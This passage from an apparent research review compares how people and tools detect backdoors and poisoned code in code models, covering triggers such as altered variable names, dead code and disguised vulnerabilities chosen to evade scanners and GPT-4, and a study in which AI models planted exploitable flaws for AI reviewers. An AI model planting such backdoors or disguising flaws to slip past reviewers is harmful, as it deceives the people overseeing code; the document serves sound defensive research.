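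The increase from no detections to one therefore doesn't measure the warning's effect. It also isn't good evidence that warnings hardly help, and the randomised experiment by Braz and colleagues found a large benefit from a security instruction. With so few people, the study could have missed even a sizeable benefit. Nobody had found a backdoor before the warning, so McNemar's test would have given a significant result only if at least six of the 14 people had found the same backdoor afterwards.

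The earlier study can't provide a before-and-after comparison either, because it reports no detection rate for the first phase. Its time limit also changed in the opposite direction, from one minute per file to two. Participants talked to an interviewer as they worked, which Langford and colleagues acknowledge may have influenced the answers.

A second group could get the same extra five minutes and be asked to look for mistakes in general, with no mention of backdoors. Both groups would be equally tired and familiar with the files, so a difference in new detections would show the effect of the warning. Varying the order of the conditions, as Yan and colleagues could have done, wouldn't work here because people can't forget a warning. If 5% of the unwarned group and 35% of the warned group found the backdoor, the study would need about 30 people in each group for an 80% chance of a significant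 result. It would also need shorter files or a longer session, because the warning can't help reviewers who don't reach the backdoor.

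## Human detection compared with automated detection

Many participants in the architectural backdoor studies probably ran out of time before they reached the planted lines. Software, by contrast, can process every line of a file or every example in a training set. Yet when researchers tried people and tools on the same attacks, the tools didn't consistently do better, and much of their performance depended on what each tool looks for.

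### What the tools look for

Spectral signatures and activation clustering both search a training set for examples that a model processes differently from the rest. The model turns each example into a long list of numbers, h. Spectral signatures finds the direction v in which these lists vary most and scores each example by its distance from the average, h̄, in that direction:

s = [(h − h̄) · v]²

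The defender removes the examples with the highest scores. Activation clustering reduces the model's activations for each example to a few numbers, splits the examples into two groups and treats the smaller group as suspect.

ONION checks a text for suspicious single words. It uses a language model to measure how improbable the text is (its perplexity, p), then repeats the measurement with each word removed in turn. The suspicion score of word i is p − pᵢ, where pᵢ is the perplexity without that word. ONION deletes the words with the highest scores before the text reaches the protected model.

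These three tools look for triggers, while static analysis looks for insecure payloads. It doesn't run the code, but checks it against a list of rules for known vulnerabilities. A language model can also review code for vulnerabilities without needing a fixed list.

### Four attacks that faced both

Percentages in the table below are detection rates unless labeled otherwise. The first three rows are from the AFRAIDOOR study. Where they list two figures for spectral signatures on one trigger, the first is for models that describe functions and the second is for models that name functions.

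| Hidden feature | People | Tools |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AFRAIDOOR's variable names | 4% | Spectral signatures: 1% and 30% |
| Dead code, always the same | 100% | Spectral signatures: 95% and 89% |
| Dead code, varied | 89% | Spectral signatures: 95% and 75% |
| BADCODE's added letters | 32–40% | Clustering: 4–17%. Spectral signatures: 5–8% |
| Older logging code, varied | 92–100% | Clustering: 8–27%. Spectral signatures: 7–9% |
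| SABER's asterisks | 3% | ONION: attack success fell from 81% to 62% |
| "bb" once | 86% | ONION: attack success fell from 48% to 29% |
| "bb" three times | 100% | ONION: attack success fell from 76% to 57% |
| CodeBreaker's disguised flaws | All ten people kept them | GPT-4 missed 86% |

All of these tests used tools and language models from 2024 or earlier, so they say little about what current AI reviewers can do.

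### Searching a dataset for patterns

In the AFRAIDOOR study, Yang and colleagues poisoned 5% of each training set, then removed the 5% of examples with the highest spectral signature scores. Removing examples at random would have caught about 5% of the poisoned ones. Spectral signature filtering caught 1.42% of AFRAIDOOR's poisoned examples for models that describe functions and 29.81% for models that name functions. The three engineers did about as well as guessing, so the filtering outperformed them only on the function-naming task.

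The tool had two advantages over the engineers. It could compare all 300,000 examples, while each engineer saw 375 for each attack. It also removed exactly as many examples as the attacker had poisoned, a number that a real defender wouldn't know.

The tool and the engineers both caught most of the dead code and little of AFRAIDOOR, but the tool's results depended heavily on its settings. On function names, it caught 41% of the varied dead code with one direction and 91% with two. The 75% in the table is an average over three settings.

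Rare poisoning seems to hinder spectral signatures more than it would hinder a careful reader. When Yang and colleagues poisoned only 0.5% of the data, the method caught none of the varied dead code on either task. It needs enough poisoned examples to form a pattern, whereas a person can see from a single example that a condition is impossible. But the person would still have to come across that example, and at this rate only one in 200 is poisoned.

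Catching most of the poisoned examples may not be enough to remove a backdoor. After the clean-up, the success rate of the attack that used unvarying dead code fell from 100% to about 10%. But Yang and colleagues also filtered the inputs to the retrained models and counted every blocked input as a failed attack. The remaining 10% is close to the share of poisoned examples the tool had missed, so nearly every input that passed the filter may still have triggered the backdoor. AFRAIDOOR's success rate fell only from 96% to 93% on descriptions and from 98% to 77% on names.

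Yang and colleagues call activation clustering ineffective because the smaller group it produced was usually far too large. Their figures suggest that, for function descriptions, it still put most of the poisoned examples in that group. The smaller group held 48% of all examples, and 9.4% of that group was poisoned, so it contained about 91% of the examples poisoned by AFRAIDOOR and 46% of the clean ones. A developer wouldn't delete half a dataset on that basis, but an auditor could halve the reading by starting with the smaller group. For function names, the smaller group held only about a third of the poisoned examples.

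The same two tools failed on BADCODE. Sun and colleagues emphasise that clustering caught less than 35% of the poisoned snippets and spectral signatures less than 10%, but the false-alarm rates are stronger evidence of failure. In all 16 of its tests, clustering flagged a larger share of the clean snippets than of the poisoned ones. Spectral signatures did better than chance in only four of 16 tests, and never by much more than one percentage point.

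The automated tools' failure to detect BADCODE isn't evidence that it is stealthy, because they did just as badly on the older logging code, which the students found easily. The logging code is the clearest case of people doing better than software. The tools' poor results on it are puzzling, since it is similar to the dead code in the AFRAIDOOR study, most of which spectral signatures caught. One possible reason, which neither paper tests, is that every poisoned example in the AFRAIDOOR study had the same label, while the examples in the BADCODE study kept their own descriptions and so gave the model less of a common pattern to learn.

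### Removing improbable words

The introduction to the AFRAIDOOR paper mistakenly attributes two spectral signature results to ONION, detection rates of 91.30% for unvarying dead code and 89.00% for varied dead code. ONION's actual score is the share of the most suspicious words that belong to the trigger, and it does not exceed 56% for any attack. The paper doesn't give the score for picking words at random, which would be higher for triggers that take up more of the code.

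ONION's scores also differ from human judgement. In one version of the test on function descriptions, 22% of the most suspicious words belonged to AFRAIDOOR's trigger and 23% to the varied dead code, yet the engineers found the dead code far easier to spot. This is probably because ONION measures how improbable each word is, and the words in a pointless condition are individually ordinary, while a person notices at once that the condition makes no sense.

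A defender can sometimes disable a trigger without identifying all of it. Deleting the single most suspicious word stopped the unvarying dead code from working almost every time. For the varied dead code in function descriptions, deleting one word worked only 3% of the time, but deleting five worked over 95% of the time. Deletion helped much less against AFRAIDOOR, however many words ONION removed. No human study has an equivalent measure, because participants marked suspicious items but didn't repair them.

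For SABER, Jin and colleagues measured only how often the attack still worked after ONION had deleted suspicious words. They say in the abstract that SABER bypasses "61.90% of automated detection", but this figure is the attack's success rate after ONION, and the attack can also fail for reasons unrelated to the trigger.

In counts rather than percentages, ONION reduced SABER's successes from 17 to 13 on a test set of 21 requests. It reduced the attack with one "bb" from 10 to 6 and the attack with three from 16 to 12. Each attack lost four successes, so SABER had the most successes after ONION was applied only because it had the most before. On the second set, of 22 requests, SABER lost two and the attack with three "bb"s lost one. The test therefore gives no sign that asterisks are harder for ONION to deal with than a meaningless word, even though the students found the asterisks almost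 invisible and the word obvious.

The numbers in the SABER paper's text differ from those in its table. In the text, for example, SABER's success rate on the first set is given as falling from 81.82% to 77.27%. Those rates are 18 and 17 out of 22, so they can't come from a set of 21 requests. They may come from an earlier run with the two sets swapped.

### Scanners and GPT-4 on disguised flaws

Yan and colleagues tested CodeBreaker's disguises by making 50 versions of each of 15 vulnerabilities and running five scanners on them. Semgrep, Bandit and Snyk Code missed every version of the vulnerabilities they had rules for, because the researchers had used these three scanners to choose the versions and had discarded any that were caught. The other two scanners are a fairer test because they were not used in the selection. SonarCloud caught at most 6% of the versions of any vulnerability. CodeQL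 caught 6% on average, and as many as 38% for one vulnerability.

GPT-4 missed vulnerabilities with a stronger disguise in 129 of 150 tests. In a separate test of 30 vulnerabilities that GPT-4 had missed when they were disguised, Llama 3 detected one and Gemini Advanced detected five.

The disguise hid the flaws from the tools, but it may not explain why all ten participants kept the flawed code, because they were trying to finish a program while the tools were checking for vulnerabilities. The tools could catch the original, undisguised flaws, but developers often accept flaws of that kind, as the experiment by Oh and colleagues showed. On familiar flaws, a scanner is probably far more reliable than a developer who isn't thinking about security.

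GPT-4 also raised false alarms when Yan and colleagues gave it 40 harmless snippets that each used one of two legitimate but unusual operations. It flagged all 20 snippets with the first operation as vulnerable, and 13 of the 20 with the second. A GPT-4 warning about the first operation therefore gives no information about whether the code is safe. The researchers chose the snippets to contain something that GPT-4 tended to flag, so these aren't false-alarm rates for ordinary code.

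### Newer AI reviewers

In early 2025, Amro and Alalfi (*GitHub's Copilot Code Review*, 2025) tested a preview of a Copilot feature that comments automatically on proposed code changes. They submitted code from seven collections with hundreds of documented vulnerabilities, including projects written to teach people about security flaws. Copilot made fewer than 20 comments, mostly about spelling and style. It reviewed 1,011 files from WebGoat, a well-known training project, and found one typing error. It made no comments on the 878 files it reviewed from a C program.

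Nobody submits a thousand files for review in normal work, so the volume may explain some of these failures. It can't explain all of them, because Copilot also made no comments on a cross-site scripting example of nine files. Requesting a second review sometimes helped. On one project, Copilot made no comments the first time and seven the second, some of them about passwords and unsafe input.

The review feature's design probably mattered as much as the model's ability. The automatic reviews had no instruction to look for security problems, and in the 2022 experiment by Braz and colleagues, people also did poorly without such an instruction. The review feature also skipped a configuration file because it didn't support the format, yet Copilot's chat feature found vulnerabilities in that file when asked to review it.

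AI reviewers did far better in a test from October 2026. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *CyberDual*, had six AI models plant memory errors in 14 widely used C and C++ libraries. Each attacker had to supply a working exploit, which left 1,088 valid attacks. Three AI agents that could run code then reviewed the changes, with instructions to repair any exploitable memory error. The researchers then reran each exploit and counted the attack as caught if it no longer worked.

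Claude Sonnet 5 caught 85% of the attacks, Claude Opus 4.8 caught 88% and GPT-6-Sol caught 91%. The share of attacks that survived depended heavily on where the attacker had hidden the flaw:

| Type of attack | Attacks | Sonnet 5 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-6-Sol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One change, written from a task description | 349 | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| One change, imitating a real fix | 312 | 13.9% | 13.3% | 5.4% |
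| Placed within 50 to 199 real changes | 427 | 24.4% | 17.1% | 19.4% |

Surrounding a flaw with genuine work makes it harder to find. Sonnet 5 caught 80% of 143 attacks of the third type when it reviewed the full history, and 90% of the same attacks when it saw only the altered changes and those that depended on them.

The model reviewers missed attacks in ways that resemble human failures. In 38% of its misses on the third type of attack, Sonnet 5 never displayed any of the planted lines, much like a person who runs out of time. Opus 4.8 had usually read the altered change and approved it anyway, just as programmers in eye-tracking studies can look straight at a bug without recognising it.

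GPT-6-Sol's misses show why it matters whether a study scores the verdict or the diagnosis. It left the code unchanged in only 21 of the 1,088 attacks. In another 79, it rejected the change but edited the wrong code, and about nine in ten of its reports in those cases didn't mention the planted lines. If Yang, Lee and colleagues had counted every edit as a detection, GPT-6-Sol would have scored about 98%.

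The study didn't measure a false-alarm rate, or how often the agents would reject harmless work. The reviewers' instructions said that most changes were safe, but every change in the test contained a flaw. GPT-6-Sol edited almost everything it saw, which may reflect well-founded suspicion or may be what it does with any change.

No person reviewed these attacks, so the results can't show whether AI agents are better than people at this task. The 91% isn't comparable with the 46% of instructed reviewers who found the logged password in the 2022 experiment. The agents were looking for one class of flaw and could run tests, while the people read a short piece of Java with different flaws. Yang, Lee and colleagues have released their attacks, so a fair comparison is possible. Experienced C programmers could review a sample of the single changes, mixed with harmless ones. The long histories would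 be much harder to use, since few volunteers would read 199 changes carefully.

### People working with tools

Security teams can usually use both people and software to find backdoors. The backdoor in xz Utils, a compression program, reached prerelease versions of major Linux distributions in 2024. Yang, Lee and colleagues recount that an engineer found it by chance while investigating slow logins and errors from Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory. The symptoms appeared when software ran, but a person had to decide that they were worth investigating. We can't tell from one chance discovery how often this works.

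In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a language model to write criticisms of code from an AI assistant. Contractors had deliberately inserted bugs into some of the training and test code. The model caught more bugs than contractors who were paid to review the code. On naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the model's criticisms to human ones 63% of the time.

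The model also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who worked with it caught about as many real bugs as the model did alone but reported fewer false ones, so they helped mainly by filtering out false alarms.

This division of labour should suit some backdoors better than others, because people can only filter warnings they can check. An auditor given a list of suspicious snippets could quickly confirm that a piece of dead code serves no purpose. AFRAIDOOR's poisoned examples are harder to check. On function names, spectral signatures flagged about 15,000 examples, of which about 4,500 were poisoned. The engineers could hardly tell AFRAIDOOR's examples from clean ones, so they would probably have discarded correct warnings about as readily as false ones.

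Warnings about vulnerable code may be more useful, since they can explain what is wrong. In the 2021 experiment by Braz and colleagues, a general warning helped most of the people who had missed the unchecked quantity very little. A tool that named the line and described how someone could exploit it would make the reviewer's job much easier. But McAleese and colleagues point out that a confident false warning can lead people into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided.

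The contractors in the OpenAI study were checking for bugs in general, and the inserted bugs weren't designed to pass for legitimate maintenance. A closer test would have one group of reviewers check changes with an AI agent's report on each, and another group check them without the reports. It would also need harmless changes, to show whether reviewers correct the agent's false alarms or defer to it.

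Adding a second AI reviewer is a cheaper option. In CyberDual, GPT-6-Sol caught 69% of the attacks that Sonnet 5 missed. The number of additional false alarms is unknown, and somebody would still have to deal with them.

### Language models as judges of stealthiness

Human studies are slow and expensive, so some researchers use a language model to rate how suspicious a trigger looks. *AutoBackdoor* (2025), which uses AI agents to create backdoors, relies on such ratings. A model can score thousands of examples under identical conditions, which would solve the problem of tiny reviewer panels. But the scores are evidence about people only if they reflect the features that people notice.

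None of the four studies in the first table asked people and a language model to judge the same items for the same purpose. ONION gave nearly the same score to two triggers that seemed very different to the engineers, which is a reason for caution about assuming that automated and human detection agree. However, ONION measures how improbable words are and doesn't ask for a judgement. A modern language model would presumably do better because it could explain why an impossible condition is odd, but that needs testing.

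The choice of judge can also change the result. Gemini Advanced caught some of the disguised flaws that had evaded GPT-4. GPT-4 had helped write the disguises, and the researchers had selected ones that evaded it, so using GPT-4 as the judge would have made the attack look most successful.

Related models may also miss the same flaws. In CyberDual, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 missed mostly the same attacks when those attacks imitated a real fix (kappa of 0.69). If an attacker and a judge come from the same model family, the judge may accept code that a person or an unrelated model would question. Agreement was much lower when the flaws sat among many real changes (kappa of at most 0.24 between any two of the three reviewers), so the overlap varies with how the flaw is hidden.

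Validating a model judge would require a human panel at least once. The panel and the model would label the same mixture of clean and poisoned snippets, and the researchers would compare their answers item by item. Comparing totals wouldn't be enough, because a model and a panel could each catch 40% of the poisoned snippets without catching any of the same ones. Such a model would be a poor guide to which triggers people overlook. The check would also have to cover several kinds of trigger, because a judge that agrees with people about dead code may disagree with them about variable names.

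## How study design changes the measured detection rate

A human panel that checks an AI judge would need a sound design, but the published studies follow no standard one. Their designs differ so much that nobody can compare their detection rates directly.

| Study | What was hidden | What participants knew | Prevalence | Volume and time | Participants | Comparison | Measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
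| Edmundson and colleagues | Common web vulnerabilities | To look for security flaws | Seven flaws in one program | One small web application | 30 hired developers | None | Real and false reports |
| Braz and colleagues, 2021 | A missing input check | Nothing, then a warning | Every change | One change of 140 lines | 146 volunteers | Two kinds of flaw | Flaw located |
| Braz and colleagues, 2022 | A logged password and weak hashing | Nothing, or to review for security | Every change | One change of 160 lines | 150 volunteers | Random group without the instruction | Flaw located |
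| Wu and Lu | Memory bugs | Nothing | A few patches among ordinary work | Patches under five lines | Linux maintainers | None | Patch accepted or rejected |
| Sun and colleagues (BADCODE) | Letters added to names | What image or text backdoors look like | 25% | 100 snippets per trigger | Six students | An older trigger | Flags, by majority vote |
| Yang and colleagues (AFRAIDOOR) | Changed variable names | What backdoors are | 4% | 375 snippets per trigger, at their own pace | Three engineers | Two older triggers | Flags and finishing time |
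| Ye and colleagues | Rewritten code | What image or text backdoors look like | Probably 24% | 450 snippets | 20 people with computer science backgrounds | Three older triggers | Flags, by majority vote |
| Oh and colleagues | Insecure suggestions | Nothing | Every task | Three small programs | 30 professional developers | Group without a tool | Flaw left in the program |
| Yan and colleagues (CodeBreaker) | Disguised insecure suggestions | Nothing | One of two tasks | Two small programs | Ten programmers | Clean model on another task | Suggestion kept |
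| Langford and colleagues | Backdoor in a network's code | Nothing, then a warning | About half the files | One minute per file, then two | 11 students | Clean files | Preference, then suspicious lines |
| Briglia and colleagues | Backdoor in a network's code | Nothing, then a warning | Half the files | Four files in 15 minutes, then five more | 14 practitioners | Clean version of each file | Preference, then suspicious lines |

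No two rows differ in only one column, so we can't attribute a difference in detection rate between two studies to a single factor. Some columns also vary together. All the participants who searched for triggers knew that something was hidden, but none of those who used a poisoned assistant did. The studies therefore can't show whether people notice triggers more readily than payloads.

### How prevalence changes the value of a flag

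Suppose a reviewer flags 60% of poisoned snippets and 5% of clean ones. The share of that reviewer's flags that are correct (the precision) depends on the prevalence p:

precision = 0.6p / (0.6p + 0.05(1 − p))

For 10,000 snippets, this gives:

| Prevalence | Poisoned snippets | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25%, as in the BADCODE test | 2,500 | 1,500 | 375 | 80% |
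| 4%, as in the AFRAIDOOR test | 400 | 240 | 480 | 33% |
| One in a thousand | 10 | 6 | About 500 | About 1% |

The reviewer is equally good in all three rows, but F1 falls from 0.69 to 0.43 to 0.02. In the last row, someone would have to check about 84 flags to find each poisoned snippet. Nobody knows how common deliberate flaws are in ordinary code, but one in a thousand is probably closer to what most reviewers face than one in four.

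At that prevalence, a reviewer with the same detection rate would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.06% for half the flags to be correct. The existing studies are far too small to measure a rate that low. A reviewer who raises no false alarms on 75 clean snippets, the number in each BADCODE set, could still have a true false-alarm rate of nearly 5%.

The same arithmetic applies to automated detectors. Briglia and colleagues built a detector that looks for unusual activity inside a model while it runs. In one test, it flagged all 500 requests that contained the trigger and 2.6% of the clean ones. At those rates, if one request in a thousand contained the trigger, only about 4% of the detector's alerts would be correct.

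### How rare targets change the searcher

The calculation assumes that the reviewer behaves the same way at every prevalence, but research on visual search suggests otherwise. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found that people become much less accurate when the target seldom appears. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, cutting the prevalence in that experiment from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate from 7% to 30%.

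People seem to miss more targets when targets are rare mainly because they demand more evidence before reporting one. They don't seem to get worse at telling targets from other objects. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, by an average of 1.8 standard deviations. Their sensitivity, d′, barely changed (0.13 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.37). The smaller studies tended to report the largest shifts, so the average may be too high.

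Suppose the reviewer in the example detected 60% of poisoned snippets and falsely flagged 5% of clean ones in a test where half the snippets were poisoned. If ability stays constant, a rise in misses from 7% to 30% corresponds to a threshold about 0.95 standard deviations higher. The same shift would reduce the reviewer's detection rate to 24% and the false-alarm rate to 0.5%. At 1% prevalence, about a third of the reviewer's flags would then be correct, compared with 11% without the shift.

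Other researchers have found the effect in many settings, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence from radiologists, airport screeners and drivers. The effect may be stronger for extremely rare targets. In a baggage-screening study described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

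No experiment seems to have varied prevalence in code review. The engineers in the AFRAIDOOR study, who saw few poisoned snippets, flagged less than the panels in Ye and colleagues' study. That fits the pattern, but the studies differed in too many other ways to test it.

The effect may be weaker in code review. People in visual search experiments make hundreds of quick decisions, and some of their misses may be slips. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that people missed less when they could correct their last response. Code reviewers can usually do this by going back and adding a comment. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in experiments where people learned after every decision whether they had been right. Code reviewers seldom get such feedback, because nobody knows about the flaws they missed.

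Reviewing code takes long enough for attention to drift. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) links missed rare targets to lapses of attention in an experiment with 60 people. A reviewer reading the three-hundredth harmless snippet seems at least as likely to lose focus as those participants.

### What ten or fourteen people can show

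An exact 95% confidence interval contains every true rate that is reasonably compatible with the observed count. Its lower limit is the rate at which the observed count or a higher one would occur 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit is the rate at which the observed count or a lower one would.

In the warned phase of the study by Briglia and colleagues, there was one detection among 14 people, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.2% to 34%. One of the acceptance figures in the CodeBreaker study is nine out of ten, which gives an interval of 55% to 99.7%. Both intervals are too wide for a useful estimate of either rate. Briglia and colleagues describe their results as qualitative evidence, not a measurement of the detection rate in a population.

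Comparing two groups takes more people. The usual formula for the number in each group, with a significance threshold of 5% and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, is

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true rates and p̄ is their average. To tell a detection rate of 10% from one of 30%, a study needs about 62 people per group. Fisher's exact test is more cautious and needs about 72.

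With ten people per group, Fisher's test would detect that difference only about 6% of the time. A study of that size would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true rates were about 10% and nearly 80%. Small studies can therefore reveal a large effect, such as the difference between an obvious trigger and a subtle one, but they are almost useless for ranking two subtle triggers. A non-significant result from a small study is no evidence that two attacks are equally hard to notice.

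### Many judgements from few people

Researchers sometimes try to make up for a small panel by showing each person more code. The three engineers in the AFRAIDOOR study judged 1,125 snippets between them, but their judgments are less independent than those of 1,125 people who each saw one snippet. An engineer who is reluctant to flag code will be reluctant throughout, and a snippet with strange names may look suspicious to all three.

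A rough formula shows how much information the repeated judgements contain. If k people each judge m poisoned snippets, the effective number of independent judgements is

km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between two judgements by the same person. Suppose ρ is 0.2. Three people who judge 15 poisoned snippets each then provide about 12 independent judgements, not 45. If they judged 100 each, the figure would rise only to about 14, and it could never pass 15. Ten people judging 15 snippets each would provide about 39. The formula ignores the resemblance between different people's judgements of the same snippet, so even these figures are optimistic.

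A mixed-effects model accounts for both kinds of dependence. In its simplest form, it estimates the probability that reviewer i flags snippet j from

z(probability of a flag) = a + bPⱼ + uᵢ + wⱼ

Pⱼ is 1 if snippet j is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. uᵢ is how readily reviewer i flags code in general, and wⱼ is how suspicious snippet j looks to people in general. The function z is the same one that defines d′, so b is the d′ of a typical reviewer. Because the model treats the reviewers and snippets as samples from larger populations, the interval for b is appropriately wide when there are few of either. Researchers can also let b vary between reviewers, since some are better at the task than others.

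To study the effect of a warning, researchers can add two terms to the model, gIᵢ + hIᵢPⱼ, where Iᵢ is 1 for informed reviewers and Pⱼ is 1 for poisoned code. The coefficient g measures how the warning changes reviewers' tendency to flag clean code, and h measures how it changes their ability to tell poisoned code from clean code. A detection rate alone doesn't separate these two effects.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Yinan Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) used a similar model in a survey of developers who use AI coding agents. Each developer rated how much autonomy they gave agents in up to 11 activities, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in the ratings, and differences between activities for only 2.1%. If detection varies in the same way, the measured detection rate depends heavily on which reviewers are on the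 panel.

The model can't make up for a panel of only three reviewers, because three people are too few to estimate how much reviewers vary. With three values per group, the rank-sum test that two of the trigger studies used can't produce a significant result either. The model also needs each reviewer's individual answers. Ye and colleagues recruited 20 participants who made 9,000 judgements, but majority voting reduced these to 900 verdicts.

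It also cannot account for reviewers who find one poisoned snippet and then search for the rest, as two of the AFRAIDOOR engineers did. Researchers who allow such searches should count each reviewer once.

### Isolated snippets and real projects

Most participants in these studies worked alone and reviewed short pieces of unfamiliar code. A reviewer on a real project can look up why a function exists, run the tests, search the history and ask a colleague, all of which could raise the detection rate. But a real project also contains much more code, and nobody has selected the suspicious file in advance. The detection rate on real projects could therefore be higher or lower than in these studies.

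Studies of past reviews capture these conditions but don't easily yield a detection rate. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews* (2021) is a case-control study of the Chromium OS project. In this kind of study, researchers compare reviews that missed a vulnerability with reviews that caught one. They choose how many of each to include, so the proportion of misses in their sample can't be used to estimate the proportion in the project. The sample also excludes vulnerabilities that nobody has found yet.

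Such studies can still identify influences, such as discussion among reviewers, that are absent when a laboratory participant reviews a snippet alone. An earlier analysis of review comments in the related Chromium project, which the Chromium OS study cites, found that reviewers were more likely to miss a vulnerability when their discussion was less inquisitive.

Adding a second reviewer does not necessarily solve the problem of missed flaws. Two reviewers who each catch 60% of flaws would together catch 84% if their misses were unrelated, but the same disguise may fool both. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes several attempts to help people find rare targets in visual search. Having two people search together did not work. The only method that did was inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback, and it also increased false alarms.

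AI agents are making careful line-by-line review less typical of real work. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026, and 69% (140 of the 202 who answered) agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code agents produce. Spotting problems in plausible-looking code was difficult for 51%, and reviewing large or multi-file changes was difficult for 55%. Only 21% relied on another developer to review agent-written code, and 38% relied on automated tests.

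These figures measure developers' opinions, not how many flaws they miss. The researchers recruited mainly through LinkedIn and a paid survey platform and did not seek a representative sample. They also rejected about two-thirds of the submissions, mostly because people had finished too quickly. Still, the survey gives reason to doubt that a participant who closely reads 140 lines represents a developer who has just received a large change from an agent.

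An agent can delete data or read a secret file while it works and leave no trace in the program it submits, so a study that scores only the finished code would miss this kind of harm. Of the developers who said they carefully checked most or all of an agent's code, 61% also said they often let at least one kind of agent action through without a close look.

### A protocol for a better study

In a better experiment, researchers would recruit professional developers for a study of code review and tell them that they would learn part of its purpose afterwards. Each developer would review 20 changes to a working project, with its history, tests and search tools available. One of the 20 would contain a vulnerability, a prevalence of 5%. That is still higher than in ordinary review, but a prevalence of 1% would require each person to review 100 changes. The flawed change should come in the second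 half, after reviewers have had time to get used to harmless code.

The researchers would assign participants at random to four groups:

| | Plain flaw | Disguised flaw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uninformed: asked for an ordinary review | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| Informed: told that a change may hide a deliberate vulnerability | Group 3 | Group 4 |

The difference between the columns measures how the disguise affects detection, since the plain flaw serves as an undisguised control. If both groups have the same time and tools, the difference between the rows measures the effect of the warning. Informed reviewers shouldn't know how many changes are flawed, because they might stop looking after finding one.

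To provide controls, the researchers would prepare ten of the changes in three versions, one safe, one with a plain vulnerability and one with a disguised vulnerability. Each participant would review a flawed version of one of these changes, safe versions of the other nine, and ten ordinary changes. Other participants would review the safe version of each flawed change, and comparing their responses would show whether people object to the vulnerability or to the code around it. A few of the ordinary changes should contain safe code that is as convoluted as the disguised versions, to check whether reviewers reject any code that looks convoluted.

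The study would need 288 participants, in four groups of 72, to tell a 10% detection rate from a 30% one within either row or column. Testing whether a warning helps less against disguised flaws would take roughly twice as many people for an effect of the same size, because it involves comparing two differences. Each person sees only one flawed change, so the main comparison needs no correction for repeated detections by the same person. The 5,472 reviews of clean changes would give a usable false-alarm rate, which the researchers could analyse with a mixed-effects model.

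A detection should count only if the reviewer identifies the relevant code and explains what is wrong with it. Two people who don't know which group each participant was in should score the comments. They should also check each apparent false alarm, because the reviewer may have found a real flaw that the researchers overlooked. The review tool should record which files each person opened, so that researchers can distinguish reviewers who never reached the flaw from those who read it and saw nothing wrong.

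After the participant reviewed the last change, the researchers would ask whether anything had seemed suspicious, then reveal the flaw and ask whether the participant had noticed it. The answers would help identify reviewers who had doubts but approved the change anyway. The researchers would ask only at the end to avoid alerting the uninformed groups.

Two additional groups of reviewers could test whether rare flaws are harder to catch in code, as they are in images. One group would first review a set of changes, half of them flawed, while the other would first review only clean changes. Both would then review the same flawed change, and neither would get feedback. If the second group caught the flaw less often and raised fewer false alarms on identical clean changes, that would suggest that this low-prevalence effect extends to code review.

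The researchers should preregister the study by publishing their plan before they collect data. The plan should fix the sample size, the rules for excluding participants, the definition of a detection and the main comparisons. Small choices can change the main result, as the different ways of counting acceptance did in the CodeBreaker study. If the researchers developed the attack they are testing, someone else should choose the code samples and score the answers.

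Researchers should publish every participant's anonymised answers, including those on clean code. Caruso and colleagues found about 140 results on rare targets that met their criteria, but could use fewer than half because the original papers hadn't reported enough data.
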